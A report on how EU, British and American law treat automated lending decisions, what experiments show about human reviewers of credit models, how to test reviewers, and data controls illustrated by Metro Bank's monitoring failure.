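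The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In June, a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two sides agree, lenders must comply with the existing article.

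### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Article 22 protects individuals against particular decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI systems themselves. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and only two entries on its list of high-risk uses are specific to finance. One covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals (not companies) or establish their credit scores. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

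| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an individual who wants a loan | Yes | The list names creditworthiness and credit scores |
| Scoring a limited company | No | The entry covers natural persons only |
| Pricing an individual's life or health insurance | Yes | The list names both kinds of insurance |
| Pricing motor or home insurance | No | The entry is limited to life and health |
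| Detecting financial fraud | No | The credit entry expressly excludes it |
| Timing trades or matching supplier invoices | No | No entry covers these uses |

The Act lets providers argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only carries out a narrow preparatory task. This argument cannot be used for any system that profiles individuals, so a lender cannot use it for an ordinary credit score. A sole trader is also a natural person, so a score for her business loan may well be high-risk.

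The fraud exception allows banks to stop suspicious payments without taking on the duties attached to high-risk systems. But if a bank also uses its fraud score to reduce a customer's credit limit, the system arguably evaluates creditworthiness and loses the exception. The exception does not affect the GDPR, so a bank whose system closes accounts by itself must comply with Article 22 whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

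### What Article 14 requires of the overseer

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
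- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

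Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for credit. A lender can therefore let the system decide under human-on-the-loop oversight, provided that the oversight is effective for the risk involved.

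Article 14 mainly concerns what the overseer can do, whereas the GDPR test depends on what the person did in a given decision. A lender could comply with Article 14 by giving its clerks a clear screen, good training and a working override button, and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 if the clerks never use them.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including both financial ones. The AI Act's data quality requirements follow the same timetable. Governments confirmed the compromise text on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI changes to 29 June. The Act generally exempts private firms'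 systems that are already on the market or in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Some credit models could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, considers the Act's changes on automated decisions and the reuse of data the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

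A firm may now take significant decisions by automated means without first finding an exception, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the personal data. In return, it must have safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

Two restrictions remain. First, if a decision uses sensitive data, the firm needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest. This affects, for example, a life insurer whose system sets prices from answers to medical questions. Second, a firm cannot base a solely automated significant decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of ready-made legal grounds for using data that includes preventing crime. A bank that automatically freezes suspected fraudsters' accounts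 therefore has to use a different ground.

Unlike the EU law, the Act defines a solely automated decision as one that nobody was meaningfully involved in taking. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. She also notes that the rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs decisions taken before February.

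One argument for the British approach is that it gives lenders less reason to pretend that people make their decisions. An EU lender that cannot use an exception may hire clerks to make its decisions look human, while a British lender can openly automate and spend the money on proper reviews for customers who ask for them. The weakness is that customers have to ask, so someone who believes the computer must be right, or who goes to another lender, never gets a review. A British lender also still has some reason to exaggerate its clerks' role, because the four safeguards apply only if the clerks' involvement is not meaningful.

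### No general right in the United States

American federal law gives loan applicants no general right to have a person decide or review their applications. A lender that refuses credit must give its reasons, and a consumer can dispute errors in her credit report, which the credit bureau must investigate. Even if the bureau corrects an error, she cannot insist that a person reconsider the loan.

State laws go further on paper. California has adopted rules under its privacy law that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 when they use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including lending. Consumers can opt out of such use unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Under the rules, human involvement means that the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information,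 and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is close to the European guidelines. However, California's privacy law does not cover personal data that fall under the federal financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of the data a bank collects to decide on a consumer loan.

Virginia and several other states let people opt out of profiling for significant automated decisions, but these laws commonly exempt banks or their data. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, went further by letting people appeal adverse decisions in lending, insurance and other fields, with human review where technically feasible, though banks under equivalent supervision could count as compliant. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its content, so a lender has to check the current text.

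### One refusal under each regime

Suppose that a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 480, the cut-off is 500, and the clerk who confirms the refusal agrees with the model in 99% of cases. That percentage looks damning, but it can hide a good deal of judgement. Of 1,000 applicants, say 200 score below 500, including 40 who score between 475 and 499. The clerk reverses ten refusals, all of them among those 40:

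- Scores confirmed: 990 of 1,000 = 99%
- Low scores that end in refusal: 190 of 200 = 95%
- Refusals among the 40 borderline applicants: 30 of 40 = 75%

This clerk concentrates on the cases where a second opinion is most useful. Another clerk could have the same 99% rate without ever questioning a score, if he reversed ten refusals only because somebody had entered the same application twice.

To keep the clerk's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank would need to show that the clerk looked at the applicant's file, could have approved the loan and sometimes does so in similar cases. Otherwise the refusal is solely automated, and the bank must rely on an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and offer a real human review. If an outside agency supplied the score, the agency may have made an automated decision even if the clerk was diligent. That depends on whether refusing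 95% of people with low scores counts as drawing "strongly" on the scores, which the SCHUFA judgment leaves open.

The AI Act would not change the outcome today. From 2 December 2027, if the new duties cover the model, the clerk must be able to understand its weaknesses and override it. A 99% confirmation rate would not by itself violate Article 14, but it would give the bank a reason to check for automation bias. The applicant could not use Article 14 to demand a second decision.

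In Britain, the refusal is lawful even if the clerk's role was a formality, as long as the bank used no sensitive data, had a valid ground for the processing and provided the four safeguards. The applicant can then ask for a person to intervene. If the clerk's involvement was meaningful, these safeguards don't apply, and the applicant has to use the bank's ordinary complaints procedure. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but are not bound by it, so it is uncertain whether an agency's score can itself count as the decision under the new Act.

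An American applicant would be told why she was refused and could correct a mistake in her credit report. In most states, her right to a review would not depend on whether, or how carefully, the clerk had read her file.

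## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A clerk who reads each file and can change the result may satisfy European data protection law without making the decisions more accurate. Experiments with loan applications show that people often fail to tell a model's good predictions from its bad ones. They do better when they have information about the borrower that the model doesn't have.

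### Lay people with a risk score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked 732 people, recruited online, to predict whether borrowers would default. The two Harvard researchers had trained a model on past loans from the American company Lending Club, so they knew how each loan had ended. Each participant read 40 short profiles containing the same seven facts that the model used, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan. They then estimated the risk of default in steps of ten percentage points and earned a bonus for accuracy:

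score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. A prediction of 20% scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the borrower repays and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to six conditions. These are the average scores for four of them and for the model:

| Who made the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Participants who never saw the model's prediction | 0.757 |
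| Participants who saw it and learned the true outcome after each case | 0.779 |
| Participants who saw it | 0.802 |
| Participants who made their own estimate first, then saw it and could revise | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped, but no group did as well as the model. The task was also hard for everybody. About 26% of the loans in the sample defaulted, so a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806 without reading any profiles.

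The participants were also poor judges of the model. Each saw a different set of 40 loans, so the model performed better for some than for others. When Green and Chen asked how accurate it was, participants' ratings did not rise with its actual performance in any condition, and in two conditions, people who had seen it do well rated it lower. Participants who were more confident did not make better predictions.

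One group of participants also saw which facts had pushed the risk score up or down, and only this group relied more on the model where its predictions were better. In a parallel experiment on releasing defendants before trial, people who saw such explanations relied on the model less where it was better, so the evidence in favor of explanations is weak.

A risk score can also change how much people care about risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this with 1,100 lay people and applications for government home improvement loans. Some participants estimated each applicant's risk of default, while others approved or refused the loan. Only some participants in each group saw the model's score. The researchers could then compare decisions made with and without the score on applicants who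 seemed equally risky.

People who saw the score made better estimates, but they also refused more applicants at the same level of perceived risk. In simulations based on these results, the extra caution cut government lending by 8.3% compared with what the better estimates alone would have produced. Some applicants who would have repaid are refused loans as a result, though a bank might welcome the added caution.

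Green and Chen acknowledge that their participants were lay people working online for about 20 minutes, not loan officers. But they cite research in which financial professionals were even more prone than lay people to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### Professionals with a discriminatory model

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They worked with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources.

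The "borrowers" had earlier played a game for money. The researchers lent each of them about €4.30, which tripled in value, and each then chose how much to repay. The bankers picked one borrower from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The human resources staff made similar choices between job applicants who had done timed sums.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

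The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model rated one candidate two grades above the other, they picked that candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The recommendations still influenced who got the money or the job. Professionals favoured women and Germans when they decided alone. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

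Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a model's advice, rather than automation bias. A bank's staff can be averse to a model's advice and still pass on part of its bias. They may reject good advice that would have made their choices more accurate, while bad advice still shifts their choices enough to harm a group of applicants.

Participants had only a few euros at stake and didn't have to justify their choices to a manager or customer. But follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that a real workplace might not have improved their decisions. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

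### When discretion helps

In the experiments so far, reviewers had little chance to add anything. Both research teams gave people and models the same facts about each borrower, except that the fair model wasn't given gender and nationality. With the same facts, a reviewer can improve on the model only by interpreting them better, which is what models are good at.

Real lenders often know more. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a field experiment with firms that used a scoring company's model to make monthly decisions on trade credit. Trade credit lets a business customer pay a supplier later. With the scoring company's help, they added a slider to the software for a randomly chosen half of the firms, which let those firms adjust a customer's credit score using their own judgement.

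Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that after firms departed from the recommended credit line, late payment fell further and customers placed larger orders. Firms were chosen at random to get the slider, so this was not simply a comparison of careful lenders with careless ones. A plausible explanation is that suppliers learn things, such as a customer winning a large contract, that reach a credit file months later or never. These firms were also judging their own customers with their own money at risk, whereas a clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day has neither a supplier's knowledge nor money at risk.

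*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to the study's slides, loan officers made all the decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made decisions based on the model's result. The company presumably expected the officers to improve decisions, but bringing them back doesn't prove that they did.

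The officers' written comments suggest that they know things about borrowers that don't fit easily into a standard application form. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussant's presentation on this research, lists business prospects, support from the borrower's family, referrals, and explanations for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow.

People can also help when the model has little data. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on an automated underwriting experiment at a large car lender, cites research showing that human underwriters can consider more nuanced information when an applicant's credit file is thin. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases.

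The officer who confirmed the nurse's refusal could have used this kind of knowledge, but his screen showed him none. If he had called her staffing agency and learned that she had worked extra shifts every month for four years, he would have had a good reason to overrule the model.

### Newer studies and the meta-analysis

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of more than a hundred studies. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the meta-analysis found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and to improve it when it was not.

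In Green and Chen's first loan experiment, people who saw the model's score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the model alone. Such a model would therefore help bank officers who now decide unaided, but adding reviewers like these would worsen decisions at a bank that already lets the model decide.

Two recent field experiments are more encouraging. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The findings did not support the concern that bankers would make good AI advice worse by overriding it.

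The other experiment concerned loans. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), one of the researchers explains that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone when the reviewers chose their disagreements well. These reviewers mostly overrode the algorithm where its output seemed inconsistent. For example, it might give a high risk score to an applicant whose listed risk factors are nearly all favourable. Reviewers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse, so general scepticism towards AI did not help.

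The older finding that holds up best is that people struggle to recognise bad output. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the newer studies weaken the broader claim that human involvement makes financial decisions worse. Reviewers can improve decisions if they have extra information or a reliable sign that the model has gone wrong.

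The loan experiments by Green and Chen, the Joint Research Centre, and Costello and colleagues all used models that produce a score or a grade, so they provide little evidence about how well people check a credit proposal drafted by generative AI. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a language model's tone does not reliably show whether evidence supports its answer. Reviewers who look for clumsy or hesitant wording will therefore miss a wrong figure in a well-written paragraph. To catch it, they have to compare the figures with the company's accounts.

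### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer act on wrong advice, as when a clerk confirms a refusal despite a payslip that contradicts the model's income figure. It can also make a reviewer fail to act because the system gave no advice, as when a money-laundering investigator ignores a suspicious account that triggered no alert.

Anchoring is the pull of the first number a person sees. Green and Chen measured the model's influence by comparing each estimate with what people said about the same borrower without the model:

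influence = (estimate with the model − estimate without it) ÷ (model's prediction − estimate without it)

Suppose a reviewer would put a borrower's risk at 20% on her own, and the model's estimate is 60%. If she settles on 40%, the influence is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5, so she has given both estimates equal weight. This does no harm if that weight is warranted, but people give the model similar weight when it is wrong.

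The model's estimate influences people less when they make their own first, and participants who worked this way had the best human results in the loan experiment. Even their first estimates scored 0.799, better than the 0.757 of people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned from its predictions on earlier borrowers. Pre-filling the answer form with the model's prediction did not significantly change accuracy.

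Reviewers pay less attention as they tire over a day of similar cases, and people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader dismissed on-screen alerts before sending a far too large order to the market.

Rare errors are hard to catch, even for a rested reviewer. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, an officer who reviews 200 a day sees about four errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the officer sees about one a week. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves.

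Loss of skill takes longer to develop. An officer who stops assessing applications from scratch gets less practice, and a recruit who has only ever confirmed a model's results may never learn how. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a similar problem. The online loan experiments were far too short to measure loss of skill, so there is less evidence from finance for this cause than for the others. Officers would at least keep some practice if they recorded their own view of some cases before seeing the score.

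The reviewer's own interests may favour agreement. An officer who approves a loan against the model's advice is held responsible if the borrower defaults, but one who follows the model can blame it if it is wrong. Requiring a written reason and a supervisor's consent for each override, but nothing for a confirmation, strengthens the incentive to agree. Pay linked to the number of loans approved creates the opposite problem by giving officers a reason to get around the model's rejections. *Rise of the Machines* cites research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate an applicant's figures to get the loan approved.

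### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches most of the machine's mistakes can leave the firm with more errors than before. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions made by a system, of which 2% are wrong. She corrects 60% of the wrong decisions (120) but also wrongly reverses 3% of the correct ones (294), so the number of errors rises from 200 to 374.

- Errors before the review: 10,000 × 2% = 200
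- Errors she corrects: 200 × 60% = 120
- Errors she misses: 200 − 120 = 80
- Correct decisions she reverses: 9,800 × 3% = 294
- Errors after the review: 80 + 294 = 374

The reviewer wrongly reverses only 3% of the correct decisions, but there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she introduces 294 new errors. Even if she caught all 200 original errors, she would add more errors than she removed.

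If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer detects and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0294, so the review fails the test. The break-even rate of wrong reversals is:

*w* = 0.012 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0122, or about 1.2%

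At that rate, she would correct 120 decisions and wrongly reverse another 120. More simply, the condition is that more than half of her reversals must be right. Here only 120 of 414 (29%) are.

The same reviewer would reduce errors if the system were wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. If the system improved until only 1% of its decisions were wrong, she could wrongly reverse no more than about 0.6% of the correct ones to avoid adding errors overall. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was already better than the people.

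Errors are rarely equally serious, so the number of corrections has to be multiplied by the cost of a machine error, and the number of wrong reversals by the cost of a wrong reversal. With 120 corrections and 294 wrong reversals, the review still saves money, before staff costs, if a machine error costs more than 2.45 times as much as a wrong reversal (294 ÷ 120).

For example, the decisions might be payments to suppliers, and the 200 errors fraudulent invoices of £2,000 each. A wrong reversal would only delay a genuine payment, at a cost of perhaps £20. The reviewer would save 120 × £2,000 = £240,000, and the delays she caused would cost 294 × £20 = £5,880. At three minutes per payment, she would need 500 hours, which would be well worth paying for.

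The value of human review is less clear in lending. A lender can estimate what a default costs it, but the applicant bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal. If the lender counts only its own losses, it will overrate a reviewer who mostly turns approvals into refusals.

### Green's critique and "humanwashing"

Ben Green used the findings from his experiments to criticise the law. As Wilson and colleagues recount, he argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules protect nobody. In Green's view, they also do harm by helping to legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt one and escape responsibility for the results by pointing to the employee who reviews its output.

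Green was writing about public agencies, but EU lenders are similarly tempted to add a person just to escape the restrictions on solely automated decisions.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to describe sales talk that exaggerates human oversight, as greenwashing exaggerates how environmentally friendly a company is. They also object to the phrase "human in the loop". In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. In everyday use, a person who is "kept in the loop" receives information but normally does nothing. A firm can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person controls the system when that person is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is evidence for it.

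The trade credit experiment is evidence against any general claim that people cannot improve on a model. But Green's criticism applies whenever a rule accepts the presence of a reviewer without proof that the review works, even if some reviewers do improve decisions. The EU and British tests of meaningful involvement partly answer this objection, but neither covers whether the reviewer's changes make the decisions better.

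### Testing the reviewers

Supporters of human oversight can reply that a firm can design and test human review like any other control. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the EU's AI Act to make such tests compulsory. They also give examples of oversight working, such as when British child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

Firms have their own financial reason to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent for banking customer service. The writer, an executive at the database company MongoDB, wants banks to examine where human checks catch serious problems or change an outcome, and where they only add delay. MongoDB sells to firms that build AI systems, so it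 benefits if they spend less on reviewers, but the test he proposes is still reasonable.

Seeded errors are the most direct method. The firm puts unmarked cases with known mistakes into the reviewer's queue and stops them from taking effect after the review. For example, the tester might copy an old loan application and remove half of the income. The share of these cases that the reviewer catches estimates *d* in the condition above. The test also needs cases known to be correct, both to estimate *w* and because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise score perfectly.

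A handful of seeded cases is too few to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Seeding also makes errors less rare, which may help keep reviewers alert. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

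Seeded tests work less well for fairness, because people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in law. A court can hardly decide whether automation bias distorted a review if nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a review. A bank that had run seeded tests for a year would at least have some evidence for the expert to examine.

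In override analysis, the firm follows up real decisions in which a reviewer reversed the system and works out how many reversals were right. If an officer approves a loan the system would have refused, the firm can see whether the borrower repays. It can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid when the officer turns an approval into a refusal, so a second reviewer has to reassess a sample of those files without seeing the first decision. Comparing reversals across groups of applicants can also reveal reviewers who override the model in favour of people like themselves, one of the problems the Joint Research Centre found.

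The time a reviewer spends on each case is easy to record but also easy to misread. An officer who confirms a 12-page application in four seconds has not read it, so very short times are good evidence of rubber-stamping. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, because the officer may have been on the telephone. If managers set a minimum time per case, reviewers will learn to wait before clicking.

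Rewards should depend on whether reviewers are right, both when they agree with the system and when they override it. A bonus for every override would encourage needless overrides, while a target for cases closed would encourage quick agreement. But money alone may not be enough. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more when they chose better borrowers, and most still ignored advice that would have earned them more.

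Reviewers also need to know how they are doing. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that experiment, recommends giving them data on their performance and possible biases. However, Green and Chen's participants did worse when they learned the outcome of each loan immediately, because many switched to extreme predictions such as 0% after the first result. A monthly summary of several hundred cases, with correct and wrong reversals shown separately, should be less likely to have that effect.

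## What does it mean to control the data behind a decision?

Feedback and testing can improve reviewers' judgment only on the cases that reach them. For more than three years, a fault in a data feed at the British bank Metro Bank kept millions of payments out of the system that checked them for signs of money laundering. Those payments could not raise alerts, so the investigators who reviewed the system's alerts could not have noticed that payments were missing, however carefully they worked.

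Controlling the data behind a decision means ensuring that the data a system uses is complete, accurate, current, permitted and traceable to its source.

### How Metro Bank missed 60 million transactions

Metro switched on its automated monitoring on 6 June 2016. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a database fed the system customer, account and transaction records. The system accepted an account record only if it already held the customer's record, and a transaction record only if it already held the account's.

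The fault affected people who opened an account and used it on the same day. Their account records carried a time stamp one day after the processing day, but the program that assembled the feed looked for a stamp one day before the processing day, so it left these accounts out. The system then did not recognise the account numbers on incoming transactions, and it rejected each account's transactions until the account record was updated.

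Metro discovered the fault on 17 April 2019, while testing an upgrade to a different system, and fixed it on 21 July. By then the fault had affected about 166,000 accounts and kept 46.7 million transactions worth £31.6 billion from being monitored. Over the whole period to December 2020, including other rejected data, the bank failed to monitor at least 60.5 million of about a billion transactions, or 6.0% by number and 7.6% by value.

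The system could not process old transactions, so Metro had to recreate the checks separately. A coding error then left some customers out of this review too, and the bank did not finish it until 2022. The review produced 15,108 alerts, 153 additional reports of suspicious activity and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

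The FCA describes Metro's system in terms of screening rules and detection scenarios and does not call it AI, but a machine learning model would have missed the same payments. Suppose that a model flags 80% of the suspicious payments it receives, and investigators recognise 90% of those. If 94% of payments arrive, and suspicious ones are no more likely than others to go missing, the bank catches:

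0.94 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68% of suspicious payments.

Training investigators could raise this to 75% at most, even if it made them perfect. The true loss may be larger, because someone who opens an account to move criminal money has good reason to use it at once.

Other banks had problems similar to Metro's. The law firm Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank* notes that the FCA had also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within three years, and that faulty data feeds seemed to recur in these cases.

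### Ownership and permitted use

The first control is to put a named person in charge of each data feed. Metro could not identify who had been responsible for the completeness of the monitoring data between June 2016 and January 2020. One team repaired rejected customer records, but by May 2018 it could correct only about a third of them. Most of the rest belonged to a business line whose records the team had no permission to open, and the team had no procedure for passing them on.

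Junior staff saw the danger, and in January 2018 a committee that included senior managers agreed to review the rejected data. The committee then removed this action from its final minutes because nobody had yet substantiated the concern. The subject did not appear in the committee's papers again for more than a year. A data owner therefore needs regular figures on rejected records and enough authority to get other departments to fix them.

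The owner also has to know what the firm may use the data for. Under the GDPR, a firm that collects personal data for one purpose generally cannot reuse it for an incompatible one. A bank may analyse card payments to detect fraud, but that does not entitle it to lower a customer's credit score because she often pays a pharmacy. Contracts with data suppliers can also limit how the firm uses the data.

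The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms document the intended and prohibited uses of their data when they classify it. It also describes "policy aware" data, which has attached labels that state its permitted uses and can restrict what an AI system does with it. Somebody still has to work out whether a use is lawful, and the labels will be wrong if that judgment is wrong.

### Lineage

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed on the way. The nurse's refused car loan shows why this record has to continue inside the model:

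1. Her pay records show £1,800 from her main job and £1,100 from agency shifts.
2. The lender's application system correctly adds them up to £2,900.
3. After the supplier's update, the model classes the agency pay as irregular and drops it.
4. The model calculates her score from an income of £1,800.

A check that stopped at the second step would have found nothing wrong. With lineage for all four steps, an analyst could compare the income that entered the model with the income behind the score, and find every other applicant for whom the two differed. Anyone who later reconstructs a single decision needs the same lineage.

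Old systems and manual steps make data lineage expensive to track. If an employee copies figures from one spreadsheet into another, no program records the transfer unless the firm has set one up to do so. Firms can reasonably start by tracking the inputs that influence their most important decisions.

### Reconciling the source with the model

Completeness reconciliation compares the records a system should have received with those it did receive. Metro introduced a daily check of this kind on 17 December 2020, four and a half years after the monitoring began:

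records sent = records received + records rejected

If the two sides differed, the bank's financial crime staff got an email. This check is necessary, but the two sides could match while the time-stamp fault continued. The right-hand side includes the rejected transactions, and neither side includes the missing account records, because the database never sent them.

A firm therefore also needs to compare everything in the source with everything sent. Metro did this for accounts in its 2019 review and found about 238,000 missing, though most of those unaffected by the fault had no transactions. The firm must also compare the number of rejections with a normal level. Metro's rejected transaction records fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August, after the repair. But the bank did not have a clear view of them until December 2020, because internal transfers that needed no monitoring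 were mixed in with customers' payments.

What the firm counts also matters. In March 2018, an internal report at Metro found that only 0.48% of customers were missing from the system, which might have reassured a manager. The same report put missing transactions at 10.8%, although internal transfers inflated that figure. During 2020, Metro reconciled its customers and accounts and found few gaps, but those checks did not cover transactions.

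Even a count of the right records can be misleading, because a duplicate record offsets a missing one. Comparing total values and unique transaction numbers catches many of these errors.

### Accuracy, timeliness and change

Accuracy checks flag impossible values, such as a negative income, and contradictions, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. They do not catch wrong figures that are plausible, so staff also have to compare a sample of records with payslips, invoices or other original documents.

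Strict checks can make data less complete. Metro's system rejected a whole record if a mandatory field was missing, and most rejected customer records had problems with an address, postcode or country. A missing entry on a new customer's form could keep all of that customer's payments out of monitoring. A safer design would accept the record with a warning, or hold it in a queue with a deadline and a person responsible for clearing it.

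How recent the data must be depends on the decision. A credit file that lenders update monthly may not show a loan the applicant took out last week, while a fraud model may need data on a card payment made ten seconds ago. The firm can set a maximum age for each input and send the case to a person if any input exceeds it.

Access and change controls apply the maker-checker rule to data. An employee who wants to change a feed, a field's definition or the training data should need someone else's approval and a test against known cases. The supplier's update in the nurse's case should have gone through the same approval and testing, even though it changed no record in the lender's systems.

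Software can enforce some controls over data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls for machine learning in operation. In some designs, a program blocks a new model version if the developers cannot verify where its data came from. But many of the studies only propose a design or prototype, and fewer test one in realistic conditions, so a bank should not assume that such tools will work across its older systems.

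### Testing for proxies

A lender can delete ethnicity from its data and still discriminate through a proxy, an input that indirectly reveals a protected trait. The college default rate was allegedly such a proxy in the Earnest case.

One test is to try to predict the trait from the model's inputs. If a simple model can predict applicants' ethnicity from postcode, college and employer much better than chance, those inputs together reveal ethnicity, even if each looks harmless on its own.

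The next step is to remove a suspect input, retrain the model and compare the results. In a hypothetical test, a lender approves 60% of one group and 48% of another. Without the college variable, the figures are 59% and 55%, and the model predicts default almost as well. The lender then has little reason to keep the variable. The choice is harder if accuracy falls sharply, because the lender has to ask whether its business reason for using the input is legally acceptable and whether another input would work as well.

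Lenders often do not know applicants' ethnicity, which makes both tests difficult. American analysts commonly estimate it from surname and neighbourhood. This method misclassifies many individuals but can still reveal differences between groups. The EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### Documents, prompts and hidden instructions

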